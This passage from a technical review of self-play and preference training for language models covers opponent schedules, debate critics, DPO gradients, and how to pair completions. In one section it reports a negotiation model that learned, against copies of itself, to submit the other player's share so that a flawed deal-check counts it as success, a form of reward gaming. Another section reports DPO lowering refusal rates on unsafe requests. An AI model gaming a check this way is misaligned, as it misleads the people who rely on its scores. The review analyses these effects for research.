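| Always the smallest gap | 2 | 87.5% |
| Always the largest gap | 2 | 86.1% |

The default schedule came third with four times as much training as the others (512 duels to their 128, at the study's usual 64 per iteration). Hahn and colleagues warn that the scores aren't directly comparable because of this difference, but they still take the results as a sign that gradually harder opponents help and that too many very strong ones add noise.

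Even that reading is too strong, because the best and worst rules are only 1.7 points apart and a score near 87% on 956 test problems has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The paper's main results also list 88.4% for what looks like the same default setup, which is higher than any score in this comparison.

Two iterations are also too few to test a matching rule. All reputations start equal, and on the two tasks for which Hahn and colleagues plot them, they took four or five iterations to settle. The shorter runs therefore ended before reputations were a reliable guide to which models were strong. If the growing schedule was designed for eight iterations and stopped after two, its target gap would have reached only 1/7, making it almost the same rule as "always the smallest gap". The scores for these two rules differ by 0.3 points.

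The same study compared groups of four, six and eight models, which reached 87.5%, 88.0% and 86.5%. Hahn and colleagues suggest that a large group dilutes the competition each model faces. But changing the size also changed which models took part and how many judged each duel (two, four or six). If the number of duels stayed at 64 per iteration, each model took part in an average of 32, 21 and 16, so models in larger groups had less practice. These figures can't be used to decide how many checkpoints an opponent pool should hold, because checkpoints of one policy resemble each other far more than eight separately developed models do.

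The effect of the leader is easier to isolate, because the Sparta Alignment baseline uses the same matching rule but picks instructions evenly. When both methods used DPO, the leader raised the average benchmark score from 0.524 to 0.548 in one group of models and from 0.533 to 0.540 in another, but lowered it from 0.579 to 0.576 in a third. Choosing better prompts while matching opponents the same way clearly helped in only one of the three groups.

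### Gains that disappear with a new partner

A policy that improves against its own copies can still do badly against anyone else. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) found this when they trained GPT-3.5 to negotiate in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. In their game, two players divide a few books, hats and balls, and each has private point values for them. They exchange messages and then separately submit the items they want. If the two claims add up exactly to the items available, each player gets what they claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing.

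Liao and colleagues could make the game more or less competitive by changing one number. If player 1's items are worth $X$ to them and player 2's are worth $Y$ to player 2, player 1's reward is

$$R_1 = X + \lambda Y.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the players share a common goal, with $\lambda = 0$ each player's score depends only on their own items, and with $\lambda = -1$ the game is zero-sum. Training ran for up to ten rounds. In each round, the current model played 500 games against itself, so the opponent was always the newest version. The program then fine-tuned the model on the transcripts in which a player scored above average.

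In the first two settings, the gains carried over to games with people. With $\lambda = 0$, the average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 in self-play and from 0.8 to 4.9 against crowdworkers. With $\lambda = 1$, it rose from 0.7 to 12.1 in self-play and from 4.6 to 11.6 with crowdworkers.

In the zero-sum setting, by contrast, average self-play scores are always zero, so Liao and colleagues measured how often the players reached a valid deal. That rate rose in self-play, but the model did not improve in 100 games per round against GPT-4. In preliminary trials with people, it failed to reach a deal about 95% of the time.

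The model had learned to submit the other player's share instead of its own. Suppose there are three books, two hats and a ball, and the players agree that Ann gets two books and the ball while Ben gets one book and both hats. If both players are copies of the model, Ann claims Ben's share and Ben claims Ann's. The claims still add up to the full set of items, so the game counts as a deal, even though each player ends up with the wrong items. But if only Ann is the model and Ben is a person who follows the rules, both players claim one book and two hats. Their claims total four hats and no ball, so neither scores.

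Liao and colleagues attribute this habit to a shortage of useful examples. In the zero-sum game, a player who is about to lose does better by refusing to agree, so few games end in a deal with a positive score. The researchers had to relax the filter to include deals that scored zero, and with so few transcripts to learn from, an accidental trick could spread. Self-play therefore failed in the setting where its theoretical guarantees are strongest. The convergence proofs behind those guarantees assume that a player can find good responses.

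The trick works only when both sides use it, so it would have earned no reward against an opponent that played normally. A checkpoint from before the trick appeared might have been enough to provide such an opponent, whereas a snapshot refreshed every round would soon have used the trick too. This is a good reason to keep some old or outside opponents in training, but Liao and colleagues didn't test any, so their benefit here remains a conjecture.

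Self-play scores can also exaggerate progress. With $\lambda = 0$, the model's rate of valid deals with itself rose from 6.8% to 96.4%. If a player always earned 6 points from a deal, that change alone would raise its average score from 0.4 to 5.8 without any better negotiating. When Liao and colleagues left out games without a deal, the correlation between training rounds and score fell from 0.44 to 0.34 in self-play, but from 0.29 to −0.04 in games with people. Training taught the model to follow the rules and remember what was being divided, but apparently not to win a better share from a person.

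In another run, they first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on games played by GPT-4, again with $\lambda = 0$.

| Stage | Average score in self-play | Average score against people |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| Self-play round 1 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Self-play round 2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Self-play round 3 | 5.6 | 3.6 |

Between the second and third rounds, the score against people fell by 2.2 points, but a developer who tracked only the self-play score would have seen a drop of 0.2 points and no reason to stop training.

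### Selection as a stand-in for training

Training two players under several schedules is expensive, which is why Arcadia Alignment simulated training by selection when it found that a critic reduced overfitting to the judge but a stronger critic added little. The procedure, called nested best-of-$N$, starts once the judge has estimated how likely each of the 50 solutions is to be correct after reading each of its 50 critiques:

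1. For each solution, the program calculates the average estimate it would get from a critic that draws $m$ of the solution's critiques at random and uses the most damaging one.
2. The program ranks the solutions by these averages and calculates how often a proposer that draws $n$ solutions and submits the highest-ranked would submit each one.
3. Adding up the probabilities of the correct solutions gives the proposer's accuracy.

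If a solution is $k$th from the bottom among $N$, the proposer submits it with probability

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above a given solution, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. With 50 solutions and ten draws, the proposer submits the top solution 18% of the time and one of the top five 65% of the time. Researchers can set $n$ and $m$ to any values without generating more text, so they can strengthen one player without changing the other.

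A stronger critic can change which solution ranks first. Suppose a problem has two solutions, each with three possible critiques. The judge scores solution A at 0.9, 0.8 or 0.1, depending on which critique it reads, and solution B at 0.6, 0.6 or 0.5. With a random critique, A averages 0.60 and B 0.57, so A ranks first. If the critic instead draws three times with replacement and uses the most damaging critique, A averages 0.31 and B 0.53, so B ranks first. The new ranking is an improvement if A's most damaging critique describes a real mistake.

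The method is expensive, though much cheaper than training a frontier model. When Arcadia added a round in which the proposer wrote 20 replies to each critique, a single problem took about 52,500 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and cost about $500. At that price, its 28 main problems would cost about $14,000, and each further round multiplies the number of texts.

The effect of each round depended on the task. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, selection without a critic raised accuracy by about 20 points, so there was no overfitting for a critic to correct. Adding replies helped on these puzzles and on programming problems but hurt on formal proofs. Arcadia also gave the proposer extra thinking tokens, up to the length of a full debate. Debate did better than the extra thinking on the puzzles and programs but worse on the proofs.

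Some large effects on individual problems do not show up in averages across problems. On five of the ten programming problems, choosing the most damaging critiques improved the proposer's accuracy, because the better critiques included specific numbers for which the program fails. On another problem, even the best critiques contained no working counterexample, and choosing among them made the proposer less accurate.

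One of Arcadia's examples shows that a damaging critique can be wrong in its details. The program had to calculate how many steps a random walk from the centre of a star-shaped tree takes, on average, to visit every point. The proposer had guessed a formula that matched the one sample case it tried. For a tree with two arms of one point each, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also calculated 6 and found no error, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique calculated 4 and presented this as proof that the formula was wrong, which brought the judge's estimate down to zero. The formula is wrong, but the correct number is 5, because the walk needs one step to reach the first point and then four more on average to reach the other. The judge evidently didn't catch the stronger critique's arithmetic error.

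According to a follow-up comment on Arcadia's post, averaging the judge's estimates over many ordinary critiques had a large effect on the results, while favouring the most damaging critiques had almost none, except on programming problems with replies. If the same holds in training, scoring each solution against several ordinary critiques may work better than looking for a single very damaging one. DeepMind's runs used only one critique per solution.

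The method has a basic gap as evidence about opponent schedules because $m$ measures the critic's strength, not its age. Every critique comes from the same unchanged model, so the critic can't forget, cycle or fall behind the proposer. The results suggest that a fixed critic may be good enough for a proposer under mild pressure. Arcadia suggests that a stronger critic may start to matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit the ordinary one, and its experiments mostly stopped before that point. Its debaters also had no private reasoning, so critics often raised several false objections before reaching a real one. Arcadia suggests that this made the judge less likely to accept the real one.

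### Testing the refresh interval directly

No published debate or critique experiment appears to compare refresh intervals directly. Such a comparison would use the same policy, judge and amount of compute in every run and change only how often the snapshot opponent is replaced. DeepMind's critique game would suit this experiment well because its problems have an answer key.

Every run could start from the same checkpoint, which has already trained against a live copy of itself for a few hundred updates. All the opponents would then be able to persuade the judge, so any difference between runs would come from how current the opponents are. Each run would train for 1,000 more updates and refresh its opponent every 1, 50, 200 or 1,000 updates, which gives average lags of 0, 24.5, 99.5 and 499.5 updates.

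To avoid the problem with the Big 2 data, the policy should play one role in each game and the opponent the other, with the roles swapped in half the games. Only the policy's own texts should train the weights, even at an interval of 1, where the opponent's texts are also on-policy. Otherwise the live-copy run would get twice as much training data from the same number of games. The best learning rate may also depend on the interval, so each interval should be tested with the same small set of rates, instead of a rate tuned for the live copy.

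One run per interval would not be enough. If accuracy varies across repeated runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, each interval needs at least four runs, or 16 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, about the size of the critic's effect at DeepMind. Detecting a difference of 1 point takes about 16 runs per interval.

The main measurements would be accuracy on new problems and how often the judge agrees with the answer key. Liao and colleagues' results are a reason to also test each final generator against opponents from outside its training, such as a separately trained critic that is the same for every generator. Researchers could also estimate each final generator's exploitability and play early checkpoints against late ones to detect slow cycles.

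If accuracy falls steadily as the interval grows, the opponent needs to stay current. If only the 1,000-update run does worse and the other three do equally well, an occasional refresh is enough, and developers could generate games in large batches ahead of time, as Cheng and colleagues did for Adversarial Taboo. If the 1,000-update run does as well as the others, DeepMind's frozen critics probably failed because they had never trained with that judge, rather than because they were out of date. Another set of runs could draw opponents from a pool, weighted so that their average lag matches that of the 200-update snapshot. Any difference in accuracy between the pool and snapshot runs would then come from the variety of opponents.

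## Experiments on the difference between paired completions

Researchers need a separate self-play run for each opponent schedule they compare. Comparing ways of pairing completions takes less compute, because they can build many datasets from one pool of texts and train the same model on each. As a result, there are more controlled experiments on pairs, and these help show what an opponent needs to contribute to preference data.

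### The DPO gradient

For a single pair, let $\Delta=\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)$ be the margin by which the policy favours the chosen completion, relative to the reference model. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, and its derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is $-\sigma(-\Delta)$. The reference model's probabilities are constants, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

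Training moves the weights against this gradient. The first term in the brackets raises the probability of the chosen completion, and the second lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is the weight of the pair, which is 0.5 for every pair at the first update, falls to 0.12 when the margin reaches 2, and rises to 0.88 when the margin is −2. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly.

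If the two completions are identical, the bracket is zero and the pair adds nothing to the update, however large its weight. This is the extreme case of SPIN's vanishing gap. When the completions overlap only partly, everything before the first difference still cancels, because the log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. If the chosen text is "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the rejected one ends in "Sydney" instead, the update depends only on the last word.

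### Quality and style

The label decides only which text the update favours, and nothing in the gradient measures quality, so two equally good answers in very different words can cause a large update. If the judge picked between such answers at random, the updates would mostly cancel out over many pairs. But if it tends to pick answers that are longer or have more formatting, the updates add up and the policy learns to write such answers.

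In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B on pairs of completions meant to differ only in a feature of style, the number of bold section headings. Before training, the model wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response. After DPO on pairs in which three headings were preferred to two, it averaged 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. With the labels reversed, it averaged 1.1. When both completions had three headings, the average barely changed, to 6.1.

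Supervised fine-tuning on the three-heading texts alone lowered the number of headings to 4.4, because it trained the model to imitate those texts. DPO instead trained the model to use more headings, and the model went far beyond any example in the data. A judge with a mild preference for headings would produce less consistent labels than these, but the experiment shows how much training can amplify a small stylistic difference.

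### Choosing the best and the worst

A common way to widen the difference between paired completions is to sample several, have a judge score them, and pair the best with the worst. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the expected gap between best and worst is 1.13 for two samples, 2.06 for four and 2.85 for eight. Half of each gap comes from the chosen completion being better than average, and half from the rejected one being worse.

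An alternative method pairs the best completion with a random one from the rest. This keeps the chosen completion the same but narrows the gap between the paired completions, so comparing the two methods shows whether a worse rejected completion helps.

The last two columns of the table assume a noisy judge, whose score is the true quality plus an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1. They show the true quality gap between the completions the judge ranks highest and lowest, and how often the chosen one is actually worse.

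| Samples | Quality of the best | Best minus worst | Best minus random | Best minus worst, noisy judge | Wrong labels, noisy judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.06 | 1.37 | 1.46 | 11% |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.85 | 1.63 | 2.01 | 4% |

Sampling more completions per pair makes the labels more reliable but produces fewer pairs from the same number of completions. With the noisy judge, a developer can turn eight completions into four random pairs, a quarter of them mislabelled, or into one pair that is almost certainly labelled correctly. The returns also diminish. With a perfect judge, going from two completions to four adds 0.93 to the gap, while going from four to eight adds 0.79 and requires twice as many additional completions.

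Selection also favours completions that the judge has overrated. With eight samples, the noisy judge's scores for the chosen and rejected completions differ by 4.03 on average, of which 2.01 is a difference in quality and 2.01 is the judge's error. Soft labels like those in the debate experiments would treat the whole 4.03 as a difference in quality. Random errors mostly add noise to the training signal. But if the errors come from a preference for longer texts, the chosen completions are longer than the rejected ones throughout the dataset, and sampling more completions widens that difference as fast as it widens the difference in quality.

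### The case for the chosen completion

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that a wide gap helps mainly because it tends to come with a better chosen completion. They begin with the policy that minimizes the DPO loss given unlimited data. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected completions, and developers sample the two independently, this policy is

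$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

When $\beta=1$ and the rejected completions come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$. The trained policy then has exactly the same distribution as the chosen completions, so their quality limits how good it can be. The quality of the rejected completions matters less, because adding flaws that never appear in the chosen completions hardly changes the ratio where the chosen completions are common.

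Pan and colleagues trained Tülu 3 SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model, on responses to 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, which a reward model had sorted into five tiers from best to worst. Training with the best responses as chosen and the worst as rejected raised the model's length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7 to 36.5. The score was 33.6 when the second-best responses were the rejected ones instead, and 25.8 when the second-worst were chosen and the worst rejected.

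Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the rejected responses has no consistent effect. On UltraFeedback, though, scores on AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval all fall at each step as the rejected responses improve. The effect is small but looks real. Khaki and colleagues (2024), whom they cite, had earlier compared best-against-worst with best-against-random pairs and found similar results on several tasks.

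Changing the chosen tier also changes the gap, so the first experiment can't fully separate their effects. Pan and colleagues therefore built six more datasets, including two in which they changed the gap but not the chosen quality. The chosen scores below come from the reward model, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Chosen score | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 | 64.9 | 81.2 |
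| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 | 64.7 | 81.3 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 | 64.2 | 80.5 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 | 64.0 | 80.8 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 | 61.9 | 80.5 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 | 62.6 | 78.0 |

Widening the gap between chosen and rejected completions adds 1.4 or 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 when chosen quality is fixed, while improving the chosen completions adds 8.7 or 7.1 points when the gap is roughly fixed. Per point of reward-model score, the gain on AlpacaEval 2 is 2.3 to 4.0 points for chosen quality and 0.3 to 0.9 points for the gap.

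One model sorted the training data by quality and another judged the AlpacaEval answers, so some of the benefit of "better" chosen completions may come from a style that both models rate highly. On GSM8K, where an answer is either right or wrong, the scores for the first five datasets are within a point of each other.

### Rejected completions from the current policy

Pan and colleagues also consider training in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the current policy keeps generating new rejected ones. For small $\beta$, every pair has a weight of about one half, so the rejected side contributes the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own samples. That average is zero:

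$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

This form of DPO is close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, plus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. When trained on UltraFeedback, it scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, and fine-tuning on the same chosen answers scored 35.8. With the Open Assistant 2 dataset, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7.

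By this argument, SPIN's rejected completions would add little to ordinary fine-tuning if they came from a live copy of the policy instead of a snapshot. But once the policy has moved away from the snapshot, the average over the snapshot's completions is no longer zero. Part of SPIN's advantage over fine-tuning may therefore depend on its opponent lagging behind the policy, though nobody has tested this directly.

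The origin of the rejected completions can matter even when their exact quality doesn't. When Pan and colleagues made 10% of a dataset on-policy, using the model's own outputs as the rejected completions, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4. When the chosen completions were poor, the same change raised the score only from 25.8 to 27.7. Raising the on-policy share to 20% brought no further gain.

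### Learning from two weak completions

Geng and colleagues reach a different conclusion with the same starting model. Their *delta learning hypothesis* is that a model can improve by learning the difference between two completions, even when neither completion is better than what the model already writes.

In Geng and colleagues' main experiment, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen completion and the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better and used no judge to compare the two. GPT-4o agreed with that assumption for 80.5% of pairs. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

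| Chosen and rejected completions | Average of the chosen model | Tülu 3 SFT after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs, from stronger models and rated by GPT-4o | | 63.0 |

The pairs from Qwen 1.5B helped even though that model averages 11 points below the one being trained. When GPT-4o relabeled the best of these datasets, the result changed only from 63.4 to 62.9, so the noise in the size-based labels did little harm.

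Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, always using the larger model's completion as the chosen one. GPT-4o rated samples of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Performance after training rose with the gap between the paired models' ratings up to about 0.55, then levelled off. Improving the chosen completions helped until they were about as good as those of the model being trained, but made little difference beyond that.

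They explain the effect with a simple classifier, a direction in a space of many dimensions whose accuracy depends on its angle to the true direction. Suppose the student is right 80% of the time, one teacher 60% and the other 53%. Their cosines with the true direction are then 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it along the difference between the teachers' directions, and the component of that difference along the true direction is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The rest of the difference is error, but in many dimensions it is usually almost at right angles to the student's own errors, so it does little harm at first. If training goes on too long, this error accumulates and outweighs the gain.

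An old checkpoint of the policy is a less promising weak teacher, because it probably shares many of the policy's errors. Geng and colleagues came closest to testing this when they trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own responses to those of a related 3B model. Its average over eight benchmarks rose only from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2, and fine-tuning on its own responses lowered it to 62.7. The difference between the paired responses was useful, but much less so than in the main experiment.

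### Do the two findings conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of tests. Pan and colleagues found their largest effects on AlpacaEval 2, one of the 11 tests in Geng and colleagues' average. An 8.7-point gain on that test alone would raise the average by only 0.8 points. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, AlpacaEval scores also ranged from 15.8 when the chosen answers came from Qwen 1.5B to 36.1 when they came from Qwen 3B.

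The two studies may also cover different ranges. Geng and colleagues' results level off once the gap is wide enough, and the gaps in Pan and colleagues' study may all have been past that point. If so, widening them further would have had little effect. In both studies, the quality of the chosen answers matters when they are worse than the model's own, as some in Pan and colleagues' lower tiers probably were. The two studies' scores come from different rating models on different scales, so this can't be checked from the published numbers.

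There is a real disagreement over whether a model can learn to write much better than its chosen examples. Pan and colleagues' own formula allows it, although they call the expectation "intuitively unreasonable". Suppose the reference model gives good answers half the time, while 30% of the chosen completions and 15% of the rejected ones are good. With $\beta=1$, the formula multiplies the weight of good answers by 0.30/0.15 = 2 and that of bad answers by 0.70/0.85 ≈ 0.82, so the trained policy gives good answers about 71% of the time. Fine-tuning on the chosen completions would instead pull the share of good answers down towards 30%.

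In the special case where $\beta=1$ and the rejected completions come from the reference model, the trained policy cannot exceed the quality of the chosen completions. SPIN fits this case except that its $\beta$ is smaller. When both completions come from other models, training on the gap between them can make the policy better than either. A more decisive test would vary chosen quality and the gap independently over a wide range, including gaps near zero, and report the same broad set of benchmarks for every combination.

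### When the chosen completion loses probability

Training on two completions that differ very little can make a model worse. Both completions can lose probability while the training loss falls, as happened in the first round of SPIN. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the chosen completion's probability *likelihood displacement* and ask which texts gain the probability it loses.

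In the simplest experiment, a model reads a statement and answers in one token whether it agrees. When OLMo-1B was trained on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No", averaged over ten runs, dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 during training, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and answers including "No" and "Never" became more likely.

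This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, then scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the hidden vector and the token's own vector. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. The subtraction cancels whatever the two tokens' vectors have in common, including the meaning that "No" shares with "Never".

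Suppose a token's vector has two coordinates, one for negation and one for emphasis. Let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" (1.5, 1) and "Yes" (−1, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (−0.5, −1), which points away from negation. One step in this direction changes the score of "No" by −0.5, that of "Never" by −1.75 and that of "Yes" by +0.5. If the model starts with probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10% for the three words, four such steps leave "No" at 13% and "Yes" at 87%. The loss still falls, because the score of "Never" drops far more than that of "No".

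For longer texts, Razin and colleagues measure similarity inside the model with the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden vectors over the chosen and rejected texts, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

Models were trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The chosen completions lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. Edit distance, which counts differences in the text itself, did not predict the losses. In pairs with high scores, the rejected text was often longer than the chosen one, so a judge that favours long answers may reduce these losses while teaching the model to be wordy.

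Displacement did the most harm when Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse more unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two completions from the model and labeled a refusal as preferred over an answer. The models already refused most of the time, so for more than 70% of requests both completions were refusals, and the researchers used a reward model to choose between them. DPO lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B.

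Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the drop returned when more were kept. Adding a supervised term to the loss, as Arnesen and colleagues did for debate, also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

Preference data from self-play may be especially likely to contain pairs of similar completions, because a policy produces more of these pairs as it becomes more consistent. If the policy refuses a prompt 90% of the time, two samples will both be refusals 81% of the time. Eight samples will all be refusals only 43% of the time, so a developer who draws eight can more often pair a refusal with a non-refusal.

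Geng and colleagues later saw displacement at a larger scale. Of their 21 Qwen datasets, only two left the model worse than before training, and both used the 72B model's answers as chosen and the 32B or 14B model's as rejected. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected completions both fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does more harm when both answers are much better than the model's own, because the model then learns to avoid good writing.

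### Good selectors and good pairs

A rule for ranking completions can be good at finding the best one and still produce poor pairs. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows this with a model that designs simplified 3D-printable engines. A design is feasible if a printer can make it and it fits the available space. It succeeds if it is feasible and its mass is close to a set budget. A learned critic scores feasibility and mass separately.

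Qwen2.5 1.5B wrote 16 designs for each of 1,000 engine requirements. Cieślak and Łubiński ranked the designs for each requirement by four rules and paired the top four with the bottom four, which gave 4,000 pairs per rule. One rule adds the feasibility score to the mass score. Two others do the same but first multiply the feasibility score by a small weight. The fourth, the gate, first separates designs that look feasible from those that don't and then ranks by mass.

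| Ranking rule | Feasibility difference | Mass difference | Pairs shared with the gate | Success per design | Success with best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.64 | 0.11 | 9.9% | 0.134 | 0.596 |
| Gate | 0.48 | 0.63 | 100% | 0.311 | 0.758 |
| Sum, feasibility × 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 21.0% | 0.258 | 0.571 |
| Sum, feasibility × 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 15.0% | 0.312 | 0.770 |

The success rates are averages over three training runs, and the best-of-16 column uses the same selection rule for every model. Before training, 2.6% of designs succeeded. Training on the gate's pairs raised this to 31.1%, compared with only 13.4% for the plain sum's pairs. The feasibility score dominated the sum, so the sum's pairs contrasted feasible designs with infeasible ones, and the model learned little about mass from them.

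Cieślak and Łubiński had picked the weight of 0.005 because it worked best at selecting a single design on separate validation data, and they predicted that its pairs would be close to the gate's. Instead, the designs within its pairs differed greatly in mass but hardly at all in feasibility.

A selector only has to rank a good design first, but what the policy learns from a pair also depends on which design is ranked last. Suppose design A succeeds, B is feasible but much too heavy, and C has the right mass but can't be printed. The rankings A, B, C and A, C, B are equally good for selection. When the first design is paired with the last, the first ranking gives A over C, which teaches feasibility, and the second gives A over B, which teaches mass. The policy needs to learn both. The weight of 0.1 supplied both kinds of pair and matched the gate, even though the two methods shared only 15%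 of their pairs.

In this task, replacing old samples with newer ones helped far less than pairing them differently. A second round started from a model trained on the plain sum's pairs. Ranking its new designs by the sum again gave a success rate of 0.155, while ranking designs from the same model with the gate gave 0.356.

It is unclear how far the result extends to other tasks. On GSM8K, where the two conditions were a correct answer and the right format, the sum and the gate produced pairs with nearly the same contrast, and the trained models reached 64.7% and 64.2%. Cieślak and Łubiński also preregistered a test on programs that process heart signals, using models from three families. The best selection weight did about as well as the gate because the two rules shared at least 80% of their pairs. But their method for choosing a weight that produces good pairs failed to match the gate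 in any of the three families.

In the Phi family, the new method failed even though its pairs had balanced differences on both conditions. Models trained on the gate's pairs still wrote between 79 and 113 distinct programs, while those trained with the new method wrote almost the same program for every requirement. Average within-pair differences don't reveal this kind of collapse.

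## Diversity across a preference dataset

A preference dataset's breadth is how much its pairs vary in what they teach a model. The average difference within pairs doesn't measure this. Code-Preference-Pairs, a public dataset of about 55,000 pairs, has clear differences within its pairs but little breadth, because the chosen completion is a working program with explanatory comments and the rejected one is a version with bugs.

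In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3.1 8B model on this dataset with DPO. The model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 57.9% to 70.7%, but its score on ARC-Challenge, a science test, fell from 55.0% to 45.1%. A Qwen2.5 7B model gained about as much on HumanEval and lost nothing on ARC-Challenge, so a narrow dataset doesn't harm every model equally.

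In DPO, each pair moves the weights, and training adds these movements up. Suppose each of 100 pairs contributes a step of length 1. The total movement has length 100 if all the steps point the same way, but only 10 if they are at right angles to each other. A narrow dataset can therefore greatly change one behaviour, as when Geng and colleagues' model learned to turn almost every word into a heading.

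### Measuring breadth

The simplest measure of breadth is the number of distinct words or texts divided by the total number. This ratio depends on the sample size. If a model picks evenly from 1,000 names, the ratio is about 22% for a sample of 4,500 and 10% for a sample of 10,000. The ratio also doesn't show whether a few items make up most of the sample.

*Entropy* takes frequency into account. If item $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the sample, the entropy is

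$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

and $e^H$ is the effective number of items. Ten equally common names have an effective number of 10. If one name makes up 91% of the sample and nine others 1% each, the effective number is only 1.6. But entropy treats any two different items as equally different. For long texts, where almost every completion is unique, a thousand slight variations on one essay have the same entropy as a thousand unrelated essays. Researchers can calculate entropy over words instead, but word frequencies don't capture order or meaning.

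*Embedding distance* reflects meaning more closely. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar texts, and researchers average the distances between the lists. This average can mislead too. A dataset of one poem and one program, each copied 5,000 times, may have a higher average distance than 10,000 different poems about the sea. An embedding model may also place a correct proof close to a flawed one that differs by a single minus sign.

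These measures describe the completions, but DPO learns from the contrast between the chosen and rejected completions in each pair. A developer could subtract the rejected completion's embedding from the chosen one's in every pair, then check how much the differences vary. If they all point in nearly the same direction, the model will probably learn only one contrast from the dataset, however varied the prompts are.

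### What the data must cover

A dataset has *coverage* if it contains the behaviour that training is supposed to encourage or correct. Pan and colleagues state a theorem that a DPO update doesn't change the probability of a good completion that can't appear in the data.

This can't be exactly true of a language model, because all completions share parameters. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, "Yes" gained probability although the only training pair was "No" and "Never". Even without shared parameters, changing the probabilities of A and B can change that of a third completion, C, because the probabilities must add up to one. Suppose a policy writes A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, and the only pair prefers A to B. If an update multiplies A's unnormalised probability by $e$ and divides B's by $e$, C's share falls from 30% to 17%, even if C is the best of the three. The useful part of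 the theorem is that the loss contains no term that favours C, so C can gain only as a side effect.

Being in the dataset isn't enough either. Pan and colleagues also show that a completion gains probability if it wins its comparisons more often than the policy currently predicts, and loses probability if it wins less often. At the first update, the policy predicts 50% for every comparison. A mediocre answer that always appears beside gibberish therefore gains, while an excellent answer that usually appears beside a slightly better one loses. (This result ignores shared weights too.)

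Coverage also limits which mistakes training can correct. If a policy invents a citation in one completion out of 1,000, 20,000 samples will contain only about 20 examples. A pair that includes one of these examples discourages invented citations only if the other completion has none and the judge prefers that completion.

### Where completions come from

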